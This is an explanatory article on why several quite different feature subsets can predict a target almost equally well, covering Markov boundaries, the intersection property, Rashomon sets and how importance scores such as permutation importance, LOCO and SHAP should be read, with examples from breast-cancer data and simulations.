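# Multiple near-optimal feature subsets for one prediction task, and how to read feature importance

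## Feature subsets, prediction quality and importance scores

In machine learning, a prediction task is the problem of estimating an unknown outcome (the target) from known quantities (the features). For example, a pathologist might predict whether a lump is malignant from measurements of a patient's cells, and a physicist might estimate one quantity from measurements of several others. Models rarely need every available feature, and quite different subsets often predict about equally well. This helps people who only want predictions, because they can use the cheapest subset, but it makes it harder to learn which features matter. *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (Bach, 2023) describes experts who treat a highly predictive subset of their measurements as a clue to a physical law. If other subsets predict as well, knowing only one of them misleads the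 experts, and they may need more experiments to find the real mechanism.

People usually judge which features matter by their importance scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions or accuracy. The conclusions a score can support depend on how the analyst computes it and on which other features could have made the same contribution.

### A diagnosis from 30 features

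*Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995) contains data on 569 breast masses, 357 benign and 212 malignant. The features come from digitized images of cells taken from each mass with a fine needle. They describe ten properties of the cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter, area, texture (the variation in grey level) and smoothness. Each property is recorded as a mean over the nuclei in the image, a standard error, and a "worst" value (the mean of the three largest), giving 30 features in total. These features overlap, because radius, perimeter and area all measure size, and another property, compactness, is defined as perimeter² / area − 1.

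To judge a model, analysts choose a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The loss can be the share of wrong answers for a diagnosis, and is often the squared error for a numerical target. Analysts measure it on cases held out of training, because a flexible model can fit its training cases well and still predict new ones badly. When they have few cases to spare, they use cross-validation instead. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

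Wolberg and colleagues got their best result with three of the 30 features: worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture. A single plane using those features separated benign from malignant cases with an estimated accuracy of 97.5% in repeated ten-fold cross-validation. By November 1995 the classifier had also correctly diagnosed 176 consecutive new patients. This is better evidence than the cross-validation estimate, because they had already used the earlier data to choose the three features.

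Other feature sets do about as well. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from the scikit-learn software library, trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on all 30 features, and the forest classifies 97% of held-out cases correctly. The example then groups the features by correlation, keeps one from each group and trains a new forest, which also reaches 97%. The two studies tested different kinds of model on different cases, so they can be compared only roughly, but none of these feature sets clearly predicts better than the others.

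The number of candidates is the next difficulty. There are

$$\binom{30}{5}=\frac{30\cdot 29\cdot 28\cdot 27\cdot 26}{5\cdot 4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1}=142{,}506$$

ways to choose five features from 30. Subsets of one to four features number 31,930 in all, few enough for Wolberg and colleagues to search them exhaustively. At size ten there are about 30 million, and over all sizes more than a billion.

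The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the same arithmetic in *Statistical Modeling* to argue that a prediction task can have many good models. He considers the best linear regression on five of 30 variables and remarks that many competing equations generally come within 1% of the lowest squared error. He gives three hypothetical equations of this kind. Only the eighth variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

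### How feature selection picks a subset

Bach follows the usual division of selection methods into filter, wrapper and embedded methods. A filter method rates features without training a prediction model. The simplest filters score each feature separately, for instance by its correlation with the diagnosis, and keep the top few. They don't account for overlap between features. If radius scores well, perimeter and area will too, and all three may end up in the subset. More complex filters subtract a penalty for redundancy.

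A wrapper method trains a model on each candidate subset and measures how well the model predicts. This measure is closer to what the user cares about, but each candidate requires at least one round of training. With more than a few thousand subsets, a wrapper usually needs a search strategy that skips most of them.

An embedded method selects features during training. A decision tree uses one feature for each split of the cases, and a feature it never uses drops out. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, sets many of them to exactly zero.

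Most methods of all three kinds return a single subset, with no sign of how many others came close. To say what "close" means, one needs a tolerance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, compare each model $f$ with a reference model and admit it if its expected loss is at most ε higher:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\varepsilon .$$

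The reference can be the best model available or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is. A model that passes is near-optimal. All the near-optimal models in a model class make up that class's Rashomon set. A feature subset is near-optimal if at least one model that uses only those features passes.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) instead uses a relative tolerance, admitting a model if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times that of the benchmark. The difference between absolute and relative tolerance is large when the best loss is small. An accuracy of 97.5% on the breast-cancer data means about 14 errors in 569 cases. Adding ε = 0.01 to the error rate allows up to 19 errors, whereas applying it as a proportion raises the limit only from 14.2 errors to 14.4, which allows no additional errors. A claim that a task has many near-optimal subsets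 therefore means little without knowing the loss, the tolerance and whether the tolerance is absolute or relative.

### Five importance scores

The oldest score is the coefficient in a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Its size depends on the feature's unit, so analysts usually rescale features to a common spread before comparing coefficients. For example, recording an area in square millimetres instead of square micrometres multiplies its coefficient by a million without changing the predictions.

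Tree gain, also known as mean decrease in impurity, is an importance score for decision trees and forests. Impurity measures how mixed a group of cases is. A common measure, Gini impurity, is $2p(1-p)$ for a group in which a share $p$ is malignant. It is zero for a group of one class and 0.47 for the full breast-cancer data. Each split in a tree lowers the impurity. According to the software documentation page *feature importance permutation*, tree gain credits each decrease to the feature used for the split, weights it by the number of cases at that split, averages over the trees, and rescales the scores of all features to sum to 1.

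Permutation importance works for any kind of model. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, leaves the fitted model $\hat f$ alone, and records how much the loss rises. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big],$$

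where $Y$ is the target, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others. Fisher and colleagues call the same idea model reliance and take the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference. A reliance of 1 then means that scrambling the feature does no harm, and a reliance of 2 that it doubles the loss.

Removal followed by refitting, or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), looks similar on paper:

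$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big].$$

Here $\hat f_{-j}$ is a new model trained with the same procedure but without feature $j$. After a shuffle, the original model still applies the same rule to the scrambled values. A refitted model can use other features to recover the missing information, and if they contain all of it, the score is zero.

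SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides up a single prediction. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 37% chance of malignancy and one particular patient 97%, and that it uses only area and texture. Suppose also that the expected prediction is 77% for someone who knows just this patient's area, and 47% for someone who knows just the texture. If area comes first it adds 40 points and texture then adds 20. If texture comes first it adds 10 and area then adds 50. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 45 points to area and 15 to texture, and together these make up the whole difference of 60. In general,

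$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. For a score covering the whole model, analysts commonly average the absolute values of $\phi_j$ over many cases.

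### Scores about a model and scores about the data

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish three things an importance analysis may aim to explain: one fitted model, the learner (the training procedure, with all the models it would produce from fresh samples), and the process that generated the data. Coefficients, tree gain and permutation importance, when computed once on one model, describe that fitted model and can do so accurately. If a model uses feature A and ignores a near-duplicate feature B, crediting A alone is a legitimate attribution for that model, as *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) points out.

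An importance score can mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the data. Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample for permutation importance. Let the target be pure noise with variance 1, let $X_1$ be an unrelated feature, also with variance 1, and let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$. The model $\hat f = x_1-x_2$ always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, with an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the two terms from cancelling, so the error rises to 3 and $X_1$ gets an importance of 2, although it contains no information about the target. Tree gain can also be high for uninformative features. In simulations for *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), with features correlated to uneven degrees, random forests gave their highest average gain to features that were only noise.

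LOCO comes closer to describing the data. Ewald and colleagues prove that if both the full and the refitted model are optimal under squared error, a non-zero LOCO score means that the feature has information about the target that all the other features together lack. Real models are not optimal, so in practice the score also depends on the learner. A feature that scores zero can still be informative. If the target equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$, then $X_2$ scores zero but would predict the target very well by itself.

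SHAP scores can describe either the model or the data, depending on how the analyst fills in the features treated as unknown. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two methods. The first draws the unknown values without regard to the known ones. For a linear model, the score is then $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean, so a feature with a zero coefficient gets a score of zero. The second draws values that are likely given the known ones. Chen and colleagues tried both on health-survey records of 25,535 people, with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index, which was not in the model, got no credit under the first method but some under the second, because it is correlated with features the model does use. They consider the first method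 sound for explaining a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, and the second sound for studying a natural mechanism.

### Three questions behind one chart

An importance chart shows one bar per feature, and readers tend to use it to answer three separate questions: which features the model uses, which features the task requires, and which features cause the outcome. In the breast-cancer data, these questions have different answers. The three-feature classifier uses worst area, but diagnosis probably doesn't require it, because many other measures of nuclear size are available. Large nuclei are a sign of malignancy and are not thought to cause it.

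The builders of a simulation know the true causes, so they can separate predictive importance from causal effect exactly. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained boosted decision trees to predict from eight features who would renew. The three most important features by SHAP were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer had reported.

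Advertising has no effect on renewal in this simulation because the outcome formula multiplies it by zero. The firm's advertising spending on each customer depends only on monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade and a little random noise. Usage and time since upgrade are both among the eight features, so an ideal model could drop advertising without predicting any worse. The fitted model still uses advertising because it combines these two real drivers of renewal in one number.

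Reporting a bug does not cause renewal either, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely. But customers who badly need the product report more of the bugs they meet, and their need, which the firm cannot measure, makes them more likely to renew. Bug reports therefore contain information that the other seven features do not fully provide, and even an ideal model would predict worse without them. For the regional economy, all three answers are yes, because the model uses it, no other feature can replace it, and it affects renewal.

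Even the direction of an effect in a model can be misleading, as it was for the discount. Customers with larger discounts renewed less often because the sales force gave those discounts to people who seemed likely to leave, and the model reproduced that pattern. The true effect of a discount was small and positive.

The simulation shows that charts can mislead in these ways even when the model predicts well, and that answering the causal question requires other methods. It does not show how often this happens with real charts. For advertising, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both spending and renewals from the measured features that might influence both, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. They found no evidence that advertising affects renewals (p = 0.85). The same method would not settle whether discounts affect renewals,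 because the data do not include the customer's need for the product.

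## How dependence among features makes subsets interchangeable

In the subscription simulation, an ideal model could do without advertising because usage and time since the last upgrade already contain everything that advertising reveals about renewal. Statisticians call this relation conditional independence. A target $T$ is conditionally independent of a feature $X$ given a set of features $Z$ if, for someone who already knows $Z$, learning $X$ does not change the probabilities of $T$:

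$$P(T\mid X,Z)=P(T\mid Z).$$

This is written $T\perp X\mid Z$. The target $T$ and the feature $X$ can still be strongly related overall, as renewal and advertising are, as long as $X$ adds no information about $T$ once $Z$ is known.

### Markov blankets and boundaries

A feature subset $M$ is a Markov blanket of $T$ if, once $M$ is known, the remaining features add no information about $T$. The set of all features is always a blanket, and adding features to a blanket gives another blanket. A Markov boundary is a blanket with no proper subset that is also a blanket. Every member of a boundary is therefore needed, but another boundary may have fewer members. *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) gives an equivalent description of a blanket as a subset that has as much mutual information with the target as all the features together,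 where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) prove in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* that the feature subsets that predict the target as well as possible, and contain no redundant feature, are exactly its Markov boundaries. If a target has two Markov boundaries, either subset therefore predicts it equally well.

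Their result is about models that extract all the information their features contain, but some losses can be minimized with less. Squared error, for instance, is minimized by predicting the target's mean given the features, so a feature that affects the target's spread but not its mean belongs to the boundary without improving the score.

### Strong and weak relevance

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) refers readers to a 1997 review by Kohavi and John for definitions of relevance, and the review's terms are now standard. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the target beyond what all the other features provide together. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of features, possibly the empty set. An irrelevant feature adds nothing to any set. For ideal models, the LOCO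 score in effect tests for strong relevance.

Every boundary contains every strongly relevant feature. Suppose a boundary $M$ leaves out a feature $X$. Since $M$ is a blanket, the features outside it, separately or together, add no information about the target once $M is known. $X$ therefore still adds nothing after all the other outside features are added to $M$. Together, $M$ and those features make up every feature except $X$, so $X$ is not strongly relevant.

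The converse also holds. If $X$ is not strongly relevant, the remaining features form a blanket without it. Removing features from that blanket until every one left is needed produces a boundary that excludes $X$. The strongly relevant features are therefore exactly those in every boundary. Wang and Wang prove this result, calling these features "essential variables".

Every weakly relevant feature is therefore missing from at least one boundary. It may belong to others or to none. The slightly noisy copy with a LOCO score of zero belongs to none, because the original makes it superfluous but is never superfluous itself. Irrelevant features never belong to a boundary, because each member must add information to the others.

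### The same information at a correlation of 0.2

Two features can replace each other without being much alike. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and suppose that the analyst sees only two combinations of them:

$$A=u+2v,\qquad B=u+2w.$$

Both features take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and both are odd exactly when $u=1$. A third feature, $C$, is another independent coin flip. The target is binary and equals 1 with probability $0.1+0.4u+0.4C$.

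Whether $A$ is odd reveals $u$, and $u$ and $C$ together determine the exact probability of the target. $B$ adds only $w$, which has no bearing on the target, so $\{A,C\}$ is a blanket. It is also a boundary, because without $C$ the probability could be either of two values 0.4 apart, and without $A$ there is the same uncertainty about $u$. The same argument works with $B$ in place of $A$, so $\{B,C\}$ is a second boundary. $C$ is therefore strongly relevant, and $A$ and $B$ are weakly relevant.

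The correlation between $A$ and $B$ is low. A fair coin flip has variance 1/4, so each feature has variance $1/4+4\cdot 1/4=5/4$. Their covariance comes only from the shared $u$ and is 1/4. The correlation is

$$\frac{1/4}{5/4}=0.2.$$

An analyst who groups features by correlation and keeps one from each group, as in the scikit-learn example, would probably keep both.

The two features are interchangeable only for a model that can separate odd values from even ones. A decision tree can do this with a few splits, but a linear model cannot, because the target's average rises, falls and rises again as $A$ goes from 0 to 3. The best linear estimate of $u$ from $A$ explains 20% of the variance of $u$, and the best linear estimate from $A$ and $B$ together explains a third, so adding $B$ improves a linear model. The near-optimal subsets therefore depend on the class of models as well as the data,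 whereas Markov boundaries depend only on the data.

### Different information at a correlation of 0.99

The reverse also happens. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the target be their difference, $Y=X_1-X_2$. Body weight before and after a month's diet is a case of this kind if the target is the weight lost. The variance of the target is

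$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=1+1-2(0.99)=0.02,$$

and its covariance with $X_1$ is $1-0.99=0.01$. The share of the variance that $X_1$ explains alone is the squared correlation,

$$\frac{0.01^2}{1\times 0.02}=0.005,$$

or 0.5%. By symmetry, $X_2$ alone also explains 0.5%. Together they explain all of it. Both features are strongly relevant, and the only boundary contains both.

Guyon and Elisseeff construct a similar case for classification, in which the classes overlap on each of two strongly correlated features but are perfectly separated when both are used. They also give a milder example that is probably more common. Two classes have their centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and within each class the two features vary independently with standard deviation 1. Averaging the features cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √2, even though they look redundant because each indicates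 the class in the same way. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate falls from 15.9% with one feature to 7.9% with both, so two noisy measurements of the same thing are not strict substitutes.

So correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for interchangeability. Only a perfect correlation, of 1 or −1, guarantees it, because each feature is then a rescaled copy of the other. Otherwise, it depends on whether the two features contain the same information about this particular target, given the rest of the subset. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would be nearly interchangeable if the target were their sum.

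### The intersection property

Whether a task can have several boundaries depends on a rule called the intersection property. As Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, explains, the rule is not universally valid, unlike several other basic rules of conditional independence. For sets of features $F$, $G$ and $Z$, it is the implication

$$T\perp F\mid (G,Z)\ \text{ and }\ T\perp G\mid (F,Z)\ \Longrightarrow\ T\perp (F,G)\mid Z.$$

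In words, if neither $F$ nor $G$ adds anything once the other is known, then the two together add nothing to $Z$.

The coin-flip example violates this rule. Take $F=\{A\}$, $G=\{B\}$ and $Z=\{C\}$. $A$ adds nothing to $\{B,C\}$, and $B$ adds nothing to $\{A,C\}$, because one source for $u$ is enough. But $A$ and $B$ together add a great deal to $\{C\}$.

The failure comes from combinations of values that never occur. The two premises imply that, with $C$ fixed, the target's probability stays the same when only $A$ or only $B$ changes. If every combination of $A$ and $B$ could occur, one could get from any combination to any other by changing one feature at a time, so the probability would be the same for all of them, which is the rule's conclusion. But $A$ and $B$ are always both even or both odd, so eight of the 16 combinations are impossible. Any series of single changes from an even pair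 to an odd pair passes through an impossible combination, so the probability can differ between the two groups.

Boege gives the general theorem for features with discrete values. When both premises hold, the target can depend on the two features only through the group their values fall into, which each feature determines by itself ($u$ in the example). If all the possible combinations of values form one connected group, the intersection property holds for that pair of features whatever the target is. Textbooks usually give the stronger condition that every combination has a positive probability, which is sufficient but not necessary. For continuous features, *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024) cites the corresponding condition, a joint density that is positive and continuous. Jointly normal variables also satisfy the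 intersection property if none is an exact linear combination of the others.

Neither $A$ nor $B$ determines the other, so the rule can fail without one feature being a function of another. But Boege shows that when the target and two features are all binary, the rule can fail only if one feature is a copy of the other or is the other with its two values swapped.

In *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference*, Pearl and Paz (2012) prove that the intersection property guarantees a unique boundary. Their proof is for causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, but the same steps work for probabilities. Suppose a target has two different boundaries. Let $S$ be the features they share, $F$ those only in the first, $G$ those only in the second, and $R$ those in neither.

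1. The first boundary, $S$ and $F$, is a blanket, so $G$ adds nothing to it. The second, $S$ and $G$, is also a blanket, so $F$ adds nothing to it.
2. By the intersection property, $F$ and $G$ together add nothing to $S$.
3. $R$ adds nothing to $S$, $F$ and $G$ combined, because that set contains a blanket.
4. It follows that $F$, $G$ and $R$ all together add nothing to $S$, so $S$ is a blanket.

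But $S$ is smaller than either boundary, and by definition a boundary contains no smaller blanket, so the two boundaries must be the same. In the coin-flip example, the argument fails at the second step, where it would imply that $C$ is enough by itself.

Much research rules out multiple boundaries by assumption, commonly by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no conditional independencies beyond those the causal diagram implies. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) points out that a target in a faithful distribution always has a single boundary. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) still relies on faithfulness to prove that the boundary is the unique smallest subset that minimizes the remaining uncertainty about the target. A method built on this assumption returns one subset even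 when there are several.

### The causal gene and its substitute

Statnikov and Aliferis constructed a small gene network with a known causal structure to show what a researcher can lose by finding only one boundary. The network has three genes, A, B and C, and a phenotype T, which could be the presence or stage of a disease. Genes A and C are directly linked to T, and A is a cause of T. Gene B is related to T only through confounding. A, B and T each have three levels, and certain combinations of levels never occur. As a result, A and B contain the same information about T, although neither determines the other.

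The two boundaries are {A, C} and {B, C}, and both remain boundaries however much data the researcher collects. An algorithm that returns {B, C} has made no statistical error and predicts as well as any method can, but its result omits the causal gene, A, and includes B in its place. Developing a drug that acts on B would be wasted effort, because changing B does not change T.

Better statistics would not solve this problem. Wang and Wang prove an impossibility result for measures of how strongly a feature $X$ affects a target. They ask four things of such a measure:

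- It can be calculated from the joint distribution of the observed variables.
- It is zero if the target has a unique boundary that excludes $X$.
- It exceeds a certain positive amount if the target has a unique boundary that includes $X$.
- It changes only slightly when the distribution changes only slightly.

If $X$ belongs to some of the target's boundaries but not to all of them, no measure meets all four requirements. The proof chooses one boundary and, in a tiny fraction of cases, replaces the values of every feature outside it with random ones, which makes that boundary the target's only one. The measure must then be clearly positive if the chosen boundary contains $X$ and zero if it does not. Yet the two altered distributions can be as close as one likes to the original, and so to each other. An experiment that changes A and B separately could tell them apart, but it would require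 new data of a different kind.

Boundaries have a causal meaning under stronger assumptions. According to *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis*, a boundary then contains the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, or features statistically equivalent to them. Flu is an example of the third group if the target is a disease that causes fever. Knowing that a patient has flu changes what the fever indicates about the disease, so flu is informative even though it neither causes the disease nor results from it.

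A list of the features that appear in every boundary can miss some causes and include features that have no causal role. In the gene network, the list would contain only C and miss A, which is also a cause. In the subscription simulation, bug reports belong to every boundary because they are strongly relevant, but they do not cause renewal.

Kraus, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, faced these questions with real data. They searched for boundaries of survival among 1,015 variables, including 828 small RNA molecules measured in blood, in 707 people aged 71 or over. For survival over five years they found 115 boundaries, each with 13 to 15 variables, and for ten years they found ten. In a separate group of 564 people, models built on the five-year boundaries had an average AUC of 0.73, with a standard deviation of only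 0.01. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

For two-year survival, four RNAs, a score for everyday physical function and a measure of HDL cholesterol particles appeared in every boundary. Kraus and colleagues expect these to be direct causes of survival, provided that no unmeasured variable affects both them and survival. They treat the variables found in only some boundaries as a mixture of causes and false positives. The researchers took the blood samples before the outcome, so survival cannot have influenced the measurements. But unmeasured variables are hard to rule out in this age group. An undiagnosed illness could alter a person's blood, weaken them physically and shorten their life. The RNAs, function score and HDL measure would then predict survival without causing it.

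### Exact and approximate equivalence

Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025), in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*, doubt that having several boundaries is a serious concern in practice. They study compositional data, such as the proportions of different gut bacteria, in which the features are parts of a whole and add up to a constant. Each proportion equals 1 minus the sum of the others, so no feature can be strongly relevant, and even the one microbe that causes a disease would have a LOCO score of zero in an ideal model.

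Suppose disease risk depends only on $X_1$, the first of $p$ microbe proportions that sum to one. $\{X_1\}$ is a Markov boundary, but so is the set of all the other proportions, since $X_1$ equals one minus their sum. Analysts often drop one feature to remove this redundancy. If they drop $X_1$, every other microbe becomes strongly relevant and looks important, even though it is harmless.

Bhaduri and colleagues accept that such boundaries always exist, but regard any boundary with $p-1$ features as trivial because it amounts to the full set. Their objection concerns smaller boundaries. In their example with four proportions, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent, $X_4$ is the remainder, and the target is $X_1+X_2$ plus noise. Since $X_1+X_2=1-X_3-X_4$, both $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_3,X_4\}$ are boundaries, but only because the target weights $X_1$ and $X_2$ exactly equally, as the sum constraint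 does. If the target were $X_1+0.999X_2$ plus noise, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would be the only non-trivial boundary. They conclude that such coincidences should be "vanishingly rare" in real data.

Statnikov takes the opposite view in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for discovery of multiple Markov boundaries*, calling distributions with several boundaries "abundant" in practical applications. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a tie. Exact ties occur when people build them into the data, for instance by measuring one gene with several probes or recording the same quantity in two units. When two features arise separately, Bhaduri and colleagues are probably right that the features' information about a target will almost never match exactly.

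Prediction, however, does not require an exact match. With the weight of 0.999, $\{X_3,X_4\}$ still determines $X_1+X_2$ exactly and lacks only a correction of $0.001X_2$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, leaving out this correction raises the expected squared error by at most $\sigma^2/2{,}000{,}000$. Any sensible tolerance ε is larger than that, so both subsets are near-optimal. If the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$, an analyst would need about eight million cases for the difference in weights to reach two standard errors, and far bigger differences go undetected in smaller samples.

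The same thing happens in the coin-flip example if $B$ is slightly unreliable. Suppose that the $u$ in $B$ is wrong once in a thousand times. All 16 combinations of $A$ and $B$ are now possible, the intersection property holds, and $\{A,C\}$ is the unique boundary. The best achievable squared errors are:

| Features used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $C$ | 0.17000 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 0.17016 |
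| $C$ only | 0.21000 |

With a relative tolerance of 1%, the limit is 0.1717. $\{B,C\}$ passes easily, but $C$ alone does not. A guarantee that the boundary is unique therefore gives very little information about how many near-optimal subsets there are. For jointly normal features, the guarantee holds even at a correlation of 0.9999.

Many relations in real datasets are only approximate. In the breast-cancer data, the perimeter and area of each nucleus determine its compactness exactly, but the dataset records averages over the nuclei in an image, and the formula holds only approximately for averages. Wang and Wang give breast-cancer gene sets as a practical example of multiple boundaries because the sets have nearly the same effect on survival predictions, but a nearly equal effect does not meet the strict definition.

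Data alone can hardly separate the two cases. Statnikov and Aliferis generated artificial data that closely imitate real gene-expression data, and ran their search algorithm, TIE*, on samples of increasing size. The number of best-predicting gene sets fell at first and then levelled off. For samples of 4,500 to 30,000, it stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 after they removed sets that contained another set. This is good evidence that a shortage of data is not the only reason for competing subsets. It does not prove that the remaining ties are exact, because even a sample of 30,000 cannot reveal a small enough difference.

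How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Bhaduri and colleagues want to define which features are important in principle, so a unique boundary is valuable to them even if its advantage is tiny. A physicist looking for a law might also care about a small but real difference. For someone choosing which measurements to pay for, the two subsets are equivalent.

### How many boundaries a task can have

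Statnikov and Aliferis prove that the number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of features. This happens in the coin-flip example if there are $m$ hidden coins instead of the single coin $u$, each with its own pair of features like $A$ and $B$, and the target depends on all the coins. A boundary needs one feature from each pair, and the choices are independent, so there are $2^m$ boundaries. Ten pairs give 1,024 boundaries, and 30 pairs (60 features) give more than a billion.

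Larger groups of substitutes can produce even more. Thirty features in ten groups of three have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ boundaries, compared with $2^{15}=32{,}768$ for the same features in pairs. There is an upper limit because no boundary can contain another. For 30 features the limit is

$$\binom{30}{15}=155{,}117{,}520.$$

Shamir's secret sharing, a method from cryptography, reaches it. The method can turn a secret into 30 numbers so that anyone with 15 of them can work out the secret, but anyone with only 14 learns nothing about it. If the secret is the target and the numbers are the features, every set of 15 is a boundary.

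No algorithm can list so many subsets in a reasonable time, however efficiently it finds each one. Statnikov and Aliferis expect far fewer in biological data, partly because each gene interacts directly with few others and organisms may maintain only a limited number of redundant mechanisms.

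## How limited data leaves more subsets tied

The competing subsets described so far predict equally or almost equally well in the whole population. A limited sample creates more ties, because some subsets differ in quality by too little to detect with the available data.

### A feature and its noisy copy

Let $X_1$ be a normally distributed feature with variance 1, and let the target $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1. A second feature, $X_2$, is $X_1$ plus separate noise of variance 0.05. The share of the target's variance that each feature explains, known as $R^2$, is

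$$R^2(X_1)=\frac{1}{2}=0.50,\qquad R^2(X_2)=\frac{1}{2\times 1.05}\approx 0.476 .$$

The only Markov boundary is $\{X_1\}$, and $X_2$ adds nothing to it, so with unlimited data every analyst would choose $X_1$.

Suppose instead that an analyst compares the best prediction from each feature on $n$ test cases. The expected squared error is 1 for $X_1$ and 1.048 for $X_2$. From case to case, the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.44, about nine times its average of 0.048. The average difference therefore reaches two standard errors only when

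$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.4416}{0.0476}\right)^2\approx 344 .$$

In smaller samples, $X_2$ often wins by luck. The problem grows when there are many such copies, each with its own independent noise:

| Test cases | Chance that $X_2$ beats $X_1$ | Expected number of copies ahead of $X_1$, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 220 |
| 100 | 14% | 140 |
| 300 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

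With 100 cases, the analyst usually picks the right feature when there is a single copy, but with 1,000 copies $X_1$ has practically no chance of coming first, and a new sample of 100 would almost certainly produce a different winner. The winner's error in the sample is typically about 9% lower than that of $X_1$, although its true error is about 5% higher. A search through thousands of subsets also produces an unstable winner whose error looks too low, because the more nearly equal subsets it compares, the more likely it is that one of them comes first by chance.

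An analyst who suspects that one feature is a copy of the other can tell them apart with less data. In a regression on both features, the true coefficients are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, and 84 cases are enough for the estimated coefficient of $X_1$ to be two standard errors from zero. This stops working when the regression includes many copies, because their average predicts almost as well as $X_1$.

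### Breiman's Rashomon effect

Breiman called the existence of many different models with about the same error the Rashomon effect, from which the term "Rashomon set" comes. The name refers to *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. Similarly, the five-variable regressions in his example fit the same data but point to different variables as important.

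Breiman connects the effect with instability. When many models are nearly tied, a slight change in the data makes the fitting procedure choose another one, which may look quite different. By removing a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. Even on unchanged data, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights.

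Breiman also discusses data on the survival of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables. An earlier analyst had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were important. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron then applied a similar selection procedure to 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random, with repeats, from the original patients. None of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples. In Breiman's own logistic regression, variables 7 and 11, neither of them on the earlier list, stood out. The error rate was 22.9% with only those two and 17.4% with all 19. There are about 4,000 ways to choose four of the 19 variables, and Breiman is almost certain that a substantial number of them fit nearly as well as the best.

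### Seventy genes out of 5,852

Cancer researchers had the same problem on a larger scale. By 2004, several groups had published sets of genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicts how the disease will progress, but the sets hardly overlapped. One group's list of 456 genes and another's list of 231 had only 17 genes in common. The groups had studied different patients with different laboratory methods and analyses, and any of these differences could have explained the small overlap.

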